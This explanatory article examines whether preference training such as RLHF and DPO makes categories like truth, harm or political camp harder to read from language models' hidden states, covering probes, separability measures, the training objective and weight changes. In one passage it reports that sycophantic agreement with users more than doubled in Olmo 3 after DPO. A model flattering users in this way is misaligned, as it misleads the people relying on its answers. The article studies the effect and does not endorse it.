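# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make semantic categories harder to tell apart inside language models?

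## Preference training and what could be lost inside the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of several answers is better. Developers apply it, or a similar method, to a model that has already learned to predict text. It does much to turn a model that continues whatever text it receives into an assistant that answers questions helpfully and politely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes such training as largely a matter of style.

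Preference training changes the style of a model's output and also the numbers the model computes while producing it. Researchers can often use these numbers to recover distinctions that never appear in the text, such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, or which emotion a passage expresses. The question is whether preference training makes these distinctions harder to recover.

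### Hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "The city of Paris is in France." is about eight tokens, counting the full stop. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Many studies of this question examine Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so it computes about a million numbers for the sentence about Paris.

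Each layer takes the previous layer's lists and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The hidden state at "France" can therefore reflect the "Paris" that came before it, so it represents the text so far and not just one word. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used pairs of true and false sentences to find where a model represents facts. They ran the model on "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", each after a few worked examples so that the model would answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". Then they ran the false sentence again, replacing the hidden state at a single layer and token with the one from the true sentence. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they did this at any of three positions: the city, the country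 or the final token. The hidden states there carry information that the model uses to tell the two sentences apart.

Researchers more often look for a category by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the category from hidden states. If a linear probe succeeds, the category varies along a direction, which is a line through the space of 4,096 numbers. True sentences, for example, lie further towards one end of the line and false ones towards the other.

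### The stages of training

Language models are first trained to predict text, and this stage uses most of the training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model this way on 15.6 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than responding to a user. Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers the same prompt in two sentences, with the dates of Bush's time in office.

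Post-training is all the training that follows a language model's initial training on text prediction. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but only from examples of good answers to questions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare outputs for InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose training method later systems followed. The SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

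Preference training comes next. For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much the contractors would like the answer. The language model then wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

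SFT trains the model to predict every token of an example. Preference training instead uses judgments that one whole answer is better than another. It also gives the model examples of what to avoid, which SFT does not provide.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal, but it adjusts the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Since late 2024, many developers have added a further stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule. The rule might check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference, or whether code passes its tests, so the reward doesn't depend on human preferences.

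The recipes vary, and the variation matters for anyone who wants to blame a particular stage for a change inside the model.

| Chat model | Stages after text prediction | Reinforcement learning against a preference reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT, reward model, PPO | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Six rounds of SFT on selected samples, then DPO | No |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | No |
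| Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | SFT on reasoning samples, RLVR, SFT again, mixed reinforcement learning | In the last stage, alongside checkable rewards |

The stages also differ greatly in size. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 used roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only ten thousand prompts for RLVR. Text prediction can also be split into several stages. The Allen Institute's report *Olmo 3* (2025) divides it into pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts, all before post-training.

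### What "RLHF" covers

In the strict sense, RLHF means fitting a reward model to human judgements and then optimising against it by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. In everyday use, the term now covers several overlapping methods, as Lambert observes, and people apply it to DPO or to post-training as a whole.

Llama 3.1 Instruct shows how loosely the term "RLHF" can be used. Meta writes in its public model card for Llama 3.1 8B that the tuned versions use SFT and "reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF)". But Tam (2026) states in *The Neutral Mask*, a study of partisan content inside Llama 3.1 8B, that the model's post-training involved no reinforcement learning at any stage.

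Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), supports Tam's account. It describes six rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. Meta also explored PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The report describes the 405B model unless it notes otherwise, so applying it to the 8B version that most researchers study is an inference, which Tam also makes.

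Meta trained a reward model on human preferences and used it to filter training data through rejection sampling. The current chat model typically writes 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and that answer goes into the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for the next round. Human preferences therefore shape Llama 3.1 during SFT as well as DPO.

The word "human" in RLHF is also sometimes inaccurate, because preference labels don't always come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO stage of Olmo 3 uses 260,000 pairs of answers. For 125,000 of them, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one in the same family, assuming the large model's answer would be better. An AI judge scored another 125,000.

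Comparing the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct measures the combined effect of all post-training, which includes the question-and-answer format, many synthetic examples, and training on tool use, coding, safety, and preferences. If a category is harder to read in the Instruct model, any of these could be responsible.

Du and colleagues narrow the gap by adding a version of Llama 3.1 8B that has had only SFT. That version comes from the Tülu 3 project, which used different data from Meta's, so any difference between it and Meta's Instruct model is partly due to how the two were trained. A clean test needs successive snapshots from a single training run.

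### The suspicion

One reason to expect a loss is that a preference judgement contains little information. A contractor or a judge model marks one answer as better, and the model's internal representations affect that judgement only through the text it produces. If the preferred answers to two kinds of prompt are equally calm, hedged and agreeable, training doesn't reward the model for keeping the two kinds apart internally, and their hidden states might drift together.

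There is evidence that the preferred answers lean this way. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT could give long, hedging answers to simple questions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that in the 7B version of Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with the user more than doubles after DPO and stays up through RLVR. Oddly, the pairs scored by an AI judge produced less sycophancy than the pairs that simply ranked a large model's answer above a small model's, so a model can evidently become more agreeable even when no one picks answers for being agreeable.

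Tam's study includes a political example. One prompt is "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", which names a conservative American think tank. Another is "The ACLU fights for...", which names the American Civil Liberties Union, an organisation Tam's example places on the left. The base model continues each prompt from that organisation's point of view. It praises free enterprise and limited government in the Foundation's voice, and it continues the ACLU prompt as "we", on behalf of people in prison. In both cases, the Instruct model introduces the organisation from the outside and starts a list of its positions.

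The model now uses one neutral voice instead of two partisan ones, but the example suggests that it still distinguishes the camps. Its neutral answer about the Heritage Foundation calls it conservative and lists what it stands for, which a model that had lost the difference between the organisations could hardly do. An even-handed description draws on much the same knowledge as a partisan one, and the model has plainly changed how it uses that knowledge.

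Preference training is unlikely to make every category harder to tell apart. Developers reward chat models for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, which requires the model to distinguish the two. Training might therefore sharpen some distinctions and neglect others. Any loss is most likely among categories that don't affect which answer raters prefer.

### Four meanings of "degrade"

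"RLHF degrades the model's representations" could mean at least four things, and an experiment that supports one may not be evidence for or against the others.

The information could be *erased*. Nothing in the hidden states at the layer under study would then separate the Heritage prompt from the ACLU prompt by political camp, and a new probe trained on the chat model would do no better than chance. This is a strong claim because the two prompts enter the model as different tokens, so later layers would have to discard the difference.

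The distinction could be *blurred*, meaning that it is still there but less clear. Conservative and progressive prompts would overlap more, and a newly trained probe would make more mistakes but still do better than chance. How easily the groups can be separated depends on the gap between them relative to the scatter within each. If training halves both the gap and the scatter, the scores span a narrower range but the groups are as easy to separate as before, so a narrower range is weak evidence of blurring by itself.

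The category could have *moved*, meaning that the chat model separates the camps as well as the base model did, but along a different direction. A probe trained on the base model would then give wrong results on the chat model, and retraining it on the chat model would fix the problem. Tam did the reverse, fitting a partisan direction to the Instruct model and then applying it to the base model. Tam warns that the base model's scores along that direction should not be read as partisan leanings, because only a probe trained on the base model could establish those.

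Finally, the category could be intact but *disconnected*, so that a probe can still detect it easily but the model's answer no longer depends on it. Tam argues that this happened to partisanship in Llama 3.1. A probe alone can't confirm this, because it shows what the hidden states contain, not how the model uses them. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by pushing the hidden states along the category's direction and checking whether the text changes. Unlike erased content, disconnected content remains available to anyone who wants to monitor or revive it.

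Post-training can affect some categories more than others within the same model. Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of the same models and found that the direction for truth was nearly the same in both. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed more, and the one from the base model had only limited effect when they applied it to the post-trained version.

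## Measuring how well a model keeps categories apart

Most of the evidence on whether post-training blurs or moves a category comes from probes. A probe's score depends on the model, but also on the texts, layer, token and kind of classifier, so a change in the score after training can come from any of these.

### Training and testing a probe

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used a typical procedure to train probes for truth on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They started with sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They ran each sentence through the model and kept each layer's hidden state at the full stop, the first point at which the model has processed the whole sentence.

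They then trained a separate probe for each layer. The probe subtracts the average hidden state, multiplies each of the 4,096 remaining numbers by a weight, and adds up the products to get a score. A fixed S-shaped function turns the score into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where score = w · (h − m)

Here h is the sentence's hidden state, m is the average hidden state over the training sentences, and w is the list of weights. Training adjusts only w, not the language model, so that the classifier assigns high probabilities to true sentences and low probabilities to false ones. This classifier is called logistic regression, and its weights define a direction.

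The test uses sentences left out of the training. Accuracy is the share of them that fall on the correct side of a cutoff. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff.

Linear probes need to be tested on held-out sentences because hidden states have so many dimensions. If there are fewer training sentences than dimensions, a probe can almost always separate them perfectly, whatever their labels. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) excluded two subjects from a study of scientific abstracts because each had fewer than 4,000 examples, and some of the models had more dimensions than that.

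A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of the false sentences from the average for the true ones, which gives the difference-of-means direction. The natural cutoff lies halfway between the two averages. This direction can differ from the one logistic regression finds if the sentences also vary in another feature whose direction is not at right angles to the direction for truth. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference from that feature. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression and that its directions had more influence on the model's output.

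The tilt complicates comparisons of a model before and after training. If post-training changed only the other feature, the logistic regression direction could turn even though the direction for truth had not changed.

### The gap and the scatter

The Fisher ratio compares the gap between two classes with the scatter inside them:

F = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / σ²

The two μ's are the classes' mean scores, and σ² is the average of the two within-class variances. If both classes' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the best possible accuracy is Φ(√F / 2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

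For whole hidden states, the variance becomes a table of how every dimension varies with every other. The best direction is the difference of means, corrected to give less weight to directions in which the classes scatter widely. With 4,096 dimensions, the table has over eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred texts. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore select a small set of coordinates first and then smooth the estimated table.

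The silhouette score is based on distances between texts, so it doesn't require a direction. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its own class and b its average distance to the texts in the other class. Its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the overall score is the average over all texts. A score near 1 means the classes form tight clusters that are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

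### A worked example

Suppose a probe on a base model gives one class an average score of −1 and the other +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. The cutoff is 0. The probe misclassifies a text only if its score is more than two standard deviations from its class average toward the other class, so the probe is right 97.7% of the time. The Fisher ratio is 2² / 0.5² = 16.

Post-training changes the hidden states. A frozen probe is the base model's probe applied unchanged to the new hidden states, while a refitted probe is a new probe trained on them.

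| Change in the hidden states | Fisher ratio along the best direction | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUC | Refitted probe, accuracy | Meaning of "degrade" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% | None |
| Gap and scatter both shrink fourfold | 16 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% | None |
| Only the gap shrinks fourfold | 1 | 69.1% | 0.760 | 69.1% | Blurred |
| Both classes shift by +1 | 16 | 75.0% | 0.998 | 97.7% | Moved |
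| The direction turns by 90 degrees | 16 | 50% | 0.5 | 97.7% | Moved |
| The gap disappears | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | Erased |

When everything shrinks fourfold, the averages are ±0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so each class average is still two standard deviations from the cutoff. However, many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, and smaller hidden states need larger weights to give the same scores. A refitted probe can therefore do worse after the shrinkage, even though the classes are just as separable, unless the researcher rescales the hidden states first.

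When only the gap between the class averages shrinks, each average is just half a standard deviation from the cutoff. Refitting doesn't help, because the classes themselves overlap.

A shift leaves the lower class centred on the old cutoff, so half its members are on the wrong side. Nearly all of the upper class is still on the right side, so accuracy averages 75% across the two classes. The AUC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed, and refitting the probe moves the cutoff to +1. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of bluffing, reports a similar case in which a frozen probe's average score for both classes ended up above the old cutoff, while its AUC mostly stayed above 0.9.

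The rotation is easier to picture with a second dimension in which the classes scatter equally but don't differ. After a 90-degree turn, they differ only in that dimension, but the frozen probe still uses the first.

In real models, the direction may rotate only partway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the training stages of Olmo 3 using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine between the base model's direction and the post-trained ones was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. In the worked example, a cosine of 0.72 would lower the frozen probe's accuracy only to about 92.5%.

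A frozen probe does worse than guessing when the direction that separates the categories turns by more than 90 degrees. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fitted on one version of a task fell to 0.28 on another version, where refitted probes reached a perfect 1.0.

In one dimension, the silhouette score falls as the gap in the example shrinks. A text at the centre of its class scores about 0.80 at first and 0.32 afterwards. But if the classes keep their original gap and also scatter by 0.5 in each of 4,095 other dimensions, the silhouette is about 0.001, even though the best linear probe is still right 97.7% of the time. A lower silhouette after training may therefore mean only that the hidden states now vary more in ways unrelated to the category.

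None of these measures would detect a category that had become disconnected.

### Ease of access, not amount of information

A refitted probe that does no better than chance looks like proof that the model has discarded a category, but it is weaker evidence than that. The model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain anything about the category that the text doesn't. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. For a category T, a text S and hidden states R:

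I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

I is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, extend this argument. If no two texts produce exactly the same hidden states, someone could in principle recover the text from them, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. Rounding aside, different texts almost never share hidden states, so post-training doesn't change the total information about truth or harm. Strict erasure is therefore nearly impossible, and "erased" can only mean that no reasonable probe finds the category.

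Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe can recover less information than a model encodes. They estimated how much BERT, an early language model, encodes about parts of speech, and compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. For Turkish, BERT appeared to carry 4.2% less information than fastText. That can't be true, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word. They attribute the result to probes trained on limited data.

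A probe measures how easily a particular kind of classifier can extract a category. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages, which contain an opponent's plans in full but are no use to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper defines usable information relative to a chosen family of predictors, such as all linear probes. Computation can increase it, as decryption does. Alain and Bengio (2016) observed this in image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Linear classifiers worked better on deeper layers, even though those layers can't contain more information than earlier ones.

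Pimentel and colleagues recommend always using the most accurate probe available, however complex. That is good advice for estimating the total information about a category, but a linear probe is better for testing whether preference training makes categories *harder* to recover, because that depends on how accessible the information is. The result then applies only to linear probes. If linear probes get worse after training while a small neural network does as well as before, the category has become harder to separate linearly but is still fairly accessible.

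### Scores at ceiling, layers and chat templates

Probes often score too high to be informative. In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), probes for the type of instruction at the start of a prompt averaged 97.8% accuracy across 14 models, where guessing would give 21%, and scored at least 85% at every layer. A measure of overall geometric similarity ranged from 0.88 to 1.0 over the same layers, so the hidden states were changing in ways the probe scores didn't reflect.

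In the worked example's terms, a fall in the Fisher ratio from 64 to 36 is a substantial blurring, but it lowers accuracy only from 99.997% to 99.87%. Using harder examples or giving the probe fewer labels makes blurring easier to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) plots probe error against the number of labelled examples with both on log scales, so halving an error of 1% is as visible as halving one of 20%. Probes for truth had lower error on the post-trained versions of Olmo 3 than on the base model at every number of labels.

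Measures that ignore labels don't solve the ceiling problem. Effective rank, for example, can drop sharply without affecting the one direction along which a category varies.

The choice of layer also affects the result. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic did so much later. If post-training moves a category's peak by a few layers, a comparison at one fixed layer could show a loss or a gain that isn't there at the peak. Choosing the best layer for each model avoids this, but only if the choice uses different texts from the final test, because using the same texts favors layers that score well by chance.

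A probe that scores well at an early layer may be detecting the wrong category. Poulis and colleagues trained probes to tell true from false sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", and the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUC near zero between layers 4 and 10, so they consistently ranked false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. A probe would behave like this if it detected whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

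The result can also depend on which token is probed. *Represented but misread* (2026) probed for the authorship of texts in base and post-trained models. Probe results at the tokens of the text itself changed little with post-training. But at the position where the model forms its answer, refitted probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one collection of texts.

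Chat templates make this harder to control. A template is the fixed set of markers and role labels that surrounds each message to a chat model. It usually adds tokens after the user's text, so the last token may not be part of the text. Base models typically haven't been trained on chat templates.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the chat template when comparing base and tuned models. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) treats the template as part of the trained model and text without it as unfamiliar input. Leaving it out weakened the difference the paper was measuring between the two models. *LLM DNA* (2025) favours leaving it out, which made its method 1–3% more accurate at recognising which models are related. Plain text for both models is better for isolating the change in the weights, and the template is better for studying the chat model as people use it. *As a Language Model* (2026)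 tests with and without the template to separate the two effects, which seems the best policy when practical.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A high score can also come from the probe's ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task to check for this. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the same 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

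Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network scores a tenth of a point higher on the real task but can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo.

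Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the result. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer. The same problem could affect a comparison between a base model and its chat version. If post-training made individual words harder to identify, a probe that relied on them would get worse even if the category stayed as clear as before.

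*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes ran on a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, so researchers need to repeat the control task for every model they compare. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) says that control tasks are designed for properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. Truth and harmfulness are properties of whole sentences.

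Belinkov also describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues. They built training data in which every example had the same value of some property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property from the trained model. A model can evidently keep a distinction without being rewarded for making it, so preference training's ignoring a category isn't in itself a reason to expect blurring.

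### The task-format study

A probe can also succeed by picking up superficial differences between the texts. Saglam and colleagues tested for this by masking subject-specific words in scientific abstracts. Probes could no longer perfectly separate computer science from electrical engineering at 10% masking, but most other pairs of subjects stayed highly separable up to 50–60% masking. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists other standard checks, such as testing on paraphrases or on words absent from the training set.

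Vocabulary is only one such difference. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the 40-layer model Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. Deduction applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, induction generalises from patterns, and abduction looks for the best explanation. They used a different benchmark for each type, taking 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0 (deduction), ARC-Challenge (induction) and αNLI (abduction). They put all the questions into the same prompt template and recorded the hidden states at the last input token.

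At layer 32, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions. The three types formed clearly separate clusters, and a test with 5,000 random relabellings ruled out chance. Results like these often pass as evidence that a model has distinct internal representations.

But each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so a probe for the benchmark also scored 100%. The benchmarks differ in obvious ways. For example, LogiQA questions come with a passage and four options, while αNLI questions have two options. When Sahoo and colleagues dropped αNLI and compared the two benchmarks with four options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so vocabulary or subject matter must also have been enough to separate them. They also report that the number of options alone predicts the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy. This is puzzling, because two options always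 means abduction, and guessing between the other two types should bring the total to about 67%.

The paper's main test uses regression to predict each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length, then subtracts the prediction. Probes on what remained scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. The paper concludes that format explains the whole separation.

The test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Subtracting everything the benchmark predicts brings the averages of the three classes together, which removes any simple linear difference between the types of reasoning, real or not. In the worked example, this would be like adding 1 to every score in one class, subtracting 1 from every score in the other, and then finding that the probe can only guess. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal. They leave it to future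 work to subtract only the number of options and the response length.

Their other two tests avoid this problem but are weak. In one, they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the reasoning matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, a little above chance. In the other, they took questions the model had got wrong and steered it along the difference between class averages. This corrected 40% of the answers, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions, but the gap was not significant (p = 0.286). With at most 15 questions, this test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

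The study establishes that a perfect probe score is no evidence of distinct representations of reasoning types when each type comes from its own dataset, though Qwen3-14B may still have them. The same flaw would affect a study that took harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. Its probe could score 100% on both the base and the chat model by detecting which collection each request came from, even if the chat model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones less well.

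### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use pairs of texts from a single source that differ in category and as little else as possible. Researchers would run these texts through successive snapshots of one training run, with and without the chat template, and record hidden states at every layer and at more than one token. At each snapshot, they would train a new probe and also apply the probe trained on the base model, unchanged. Comparing the two would help show whether the categories had become harder to separate or their representations had only shifted.

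Belinkov recommends giving every probe score a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound could come from a classifier that sees only the individual words, and the upper bound from a model trained specifically to recognise the category. The test also needs a comparison model that has had the same amount of further training without the preferences, so that any difference can be attributed to preference training in particular.

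The measurement also needs enough texts. With 400 test sentences and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a modest loss could go undetected even if accuracy looks flat across training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that the absence of a significant trend in its own results doesn't prove that the encoded information stayed constant. Researchers who want to claim that nothing was lost should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then use their data to rule out a loss of that size.

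## What the training objective and the size of the change lead one to expect

The mathematical objective of preference training determines how the probabilities of a model's answers should change, but not how the hidden states behind those answers change. There are reasonable arguments both that the training blurs semantic categories in the hidden states and that it leaves them alone. Which arguments are stronger depends partly on how much the training changes the model.

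### The objective

RLHF in the strict sense looks for the model π that maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

x is a prompt, y is an answer the model writes, r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the starting model, usually the SFT version. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers written by the new model, π. It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models. β is the amount subtracted from the objective for each unit of divergence.

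For each prompt, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective for one prompt as J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second is a penalty that vanishes only when π equals π*.

DPO uses the same relationship in reverse. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, write its loss for a pair of answers as

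loss = −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)), where r̂ = β log(π / π_ref)

and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a probe's score into a probability. The quantity r̂ is an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

The optimum has a simple effect on the odds between two answers, a and b, to the same prompt:

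new odds = old odds × exp((r_a − r_b) / β)

Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, one hedged and one blunt. The starting model gives the hedged answer 20% of the time, so its odds are 0.25. The reward model scores the hedged answer 1 and the blunt one 0.

| β | Factor | New odds | Chance of the hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.85 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 5,507 | 99.98% |

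With β at 0.5, a model that always hedged would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, so it would score 0.20. The starting model also scores 0.20, because it hedges a fifth of the time and has no penalty. Hedging 65% of the time gives the highest possible score, 0.41.

If two answers have the same reward, the factor is exp(0) = 1 and their odds stay as they were.

The formula also limits how far the answers to two prompts can converge. If the starting model hedges half the time on a second prompt with the same rewards, its odds of hedging there are four times its odds on the first. Training multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the ratio stays at four. With β at 0.5, the optimal model hedges 65% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second. With β at 0.1, the figures are 99.98% and 99.995%, and a reader would need thousands of answers to notice a difference.

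### Same outputs, different hidden states

The reward and the penalty depend only on the answers and their probabilities. Neither contains a term for hidden states, and very different hidden states can produce the same answers.

A model's hidden state at some middle layer might have two numbers. The first determines whether the model answers or refuses. The second is +1 for conservative prompts and −1 for progressive ones, but later layers don't use it. A second model could be identical except that the second number is always 0. Both models would give the same answers with the same probabilities, so they would get the same reward and incur the same penalty. A probe for political camp at that layer would be perfect on the first model and no better than chance on the second.

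The objective therefore isn't enough to predict whether separability will rise or fall, because that depends on the starting model and the route training takes. If later layers don't use a number, small changes to it don't affect the loss, so training will alter it only as a side effect of changing something else. This fits the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, in which models kept a property that was useless for their task.

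The top layer is an exception. The model multiplies the last token's hidden state at this layer by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so hidden states that point in different directions almost always give different next-token probabilities. If training makes those probabilities identical for two prompts, their top-layer hidden states must point in the same direction.

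### Why categories might merge

The argument for blurring starts from that exception. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, opens its answers about the Heritage Foundation and the ACLU in much the same way. As the next-token probabilities for the two become more alike, their top-layer hidden states have to move closer together. Training also puts less pressure on the layers just below to keep the two apart, because the difference no longer affects the next word. If the gap shrinks while the scatter from wording and length stays the same, the categories become harder to tell apart.

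The odds formula weakens this argument but does not refute it. At the exact optimum, two prompts that began with different odds still have different odds, and the top layer has to represent that difference. But real training stops before the optimum and uses a limited number of sampled answers. When the model hedges on both prompts more than 99.9% of the time, the samples contain almost no information about which prompt it hedges on more, so little preserves the difference.

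Moalla and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents trained with PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, could lose much of the variety in their internal representations, and that their performance could then collapse. Those agents learned tasks such as Atari games from scratch, over long runs in which their own behaviour kept changing the data. A language model starts preference training with rich representations, and usually trains briefly under a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The finding shows that this kind of collapse is possible, but it is weak evidence that it happens in chat models.

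### Why they might stay apart

The penalty protects any distinction that the starting model expresses in its answers. If the SFT model answers two kinds of prompt differently, and the reward doesn't favor changing that, treating them alike would increase the divergence without increasing the reward. But the penalty protects only distinctions that affect the output on the kinds of prompt used in training. The two-number model could lose its record of political camp without increasing the penalty.

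DPO constrains the model less tightly than RLHF does, because it has no separate penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, however large the gap already is. Small training steps and a short run therefore help keep the model close to its starting point, as the penalty does in RLHF.

A second reason to expect categories to survive is that an answer has more than one token. The neutral answer about the Heritage Foundation soon calls it conservative, so the model needs information about the organisation's politics a few words later, even if it didn't need it for the first word. However, the model doesn't have to store this information at the last token of the prompt, because each new token can draw on the hidden states of all earlier tokens, including those at the words "Heritage Foundation".

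The two arguments are compatible if blurring is local. A category could stay clear at the words that express it but become less clear in the late layers at the position where the answer begins. *Represented but misread* reports losses mainly at the answer position, which fits this pattern.

### How far the weights move

A third argument against blurring is that preference training hardly changes the model. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, tested this by comparing models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before and after each of 29 training stages, such as SFT or DPO. For each stage, they divided the overall size of the change in the weights by the overall size of the weights beforehand.

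Four of their model families allow a comparison between SFT and the preference or reward training that followed it:

| Model | Change during SFT | Change during the next stage | Method of the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.6% | 0.03% | DPO, for mathematics |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.9% | 0.1% | PPO |
| Mistral 7B | 3.8% | 0.7% | DPO |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.3% | 0.2% | DPO |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved the weights between 5 and 37 times as far as the stage after it. In some reasoning models, SFT moved them by 19% to 29%. If a chat model has lost a distinction that its base model had, SFT is a more likely cause than preference training, judging by the size of the changes.

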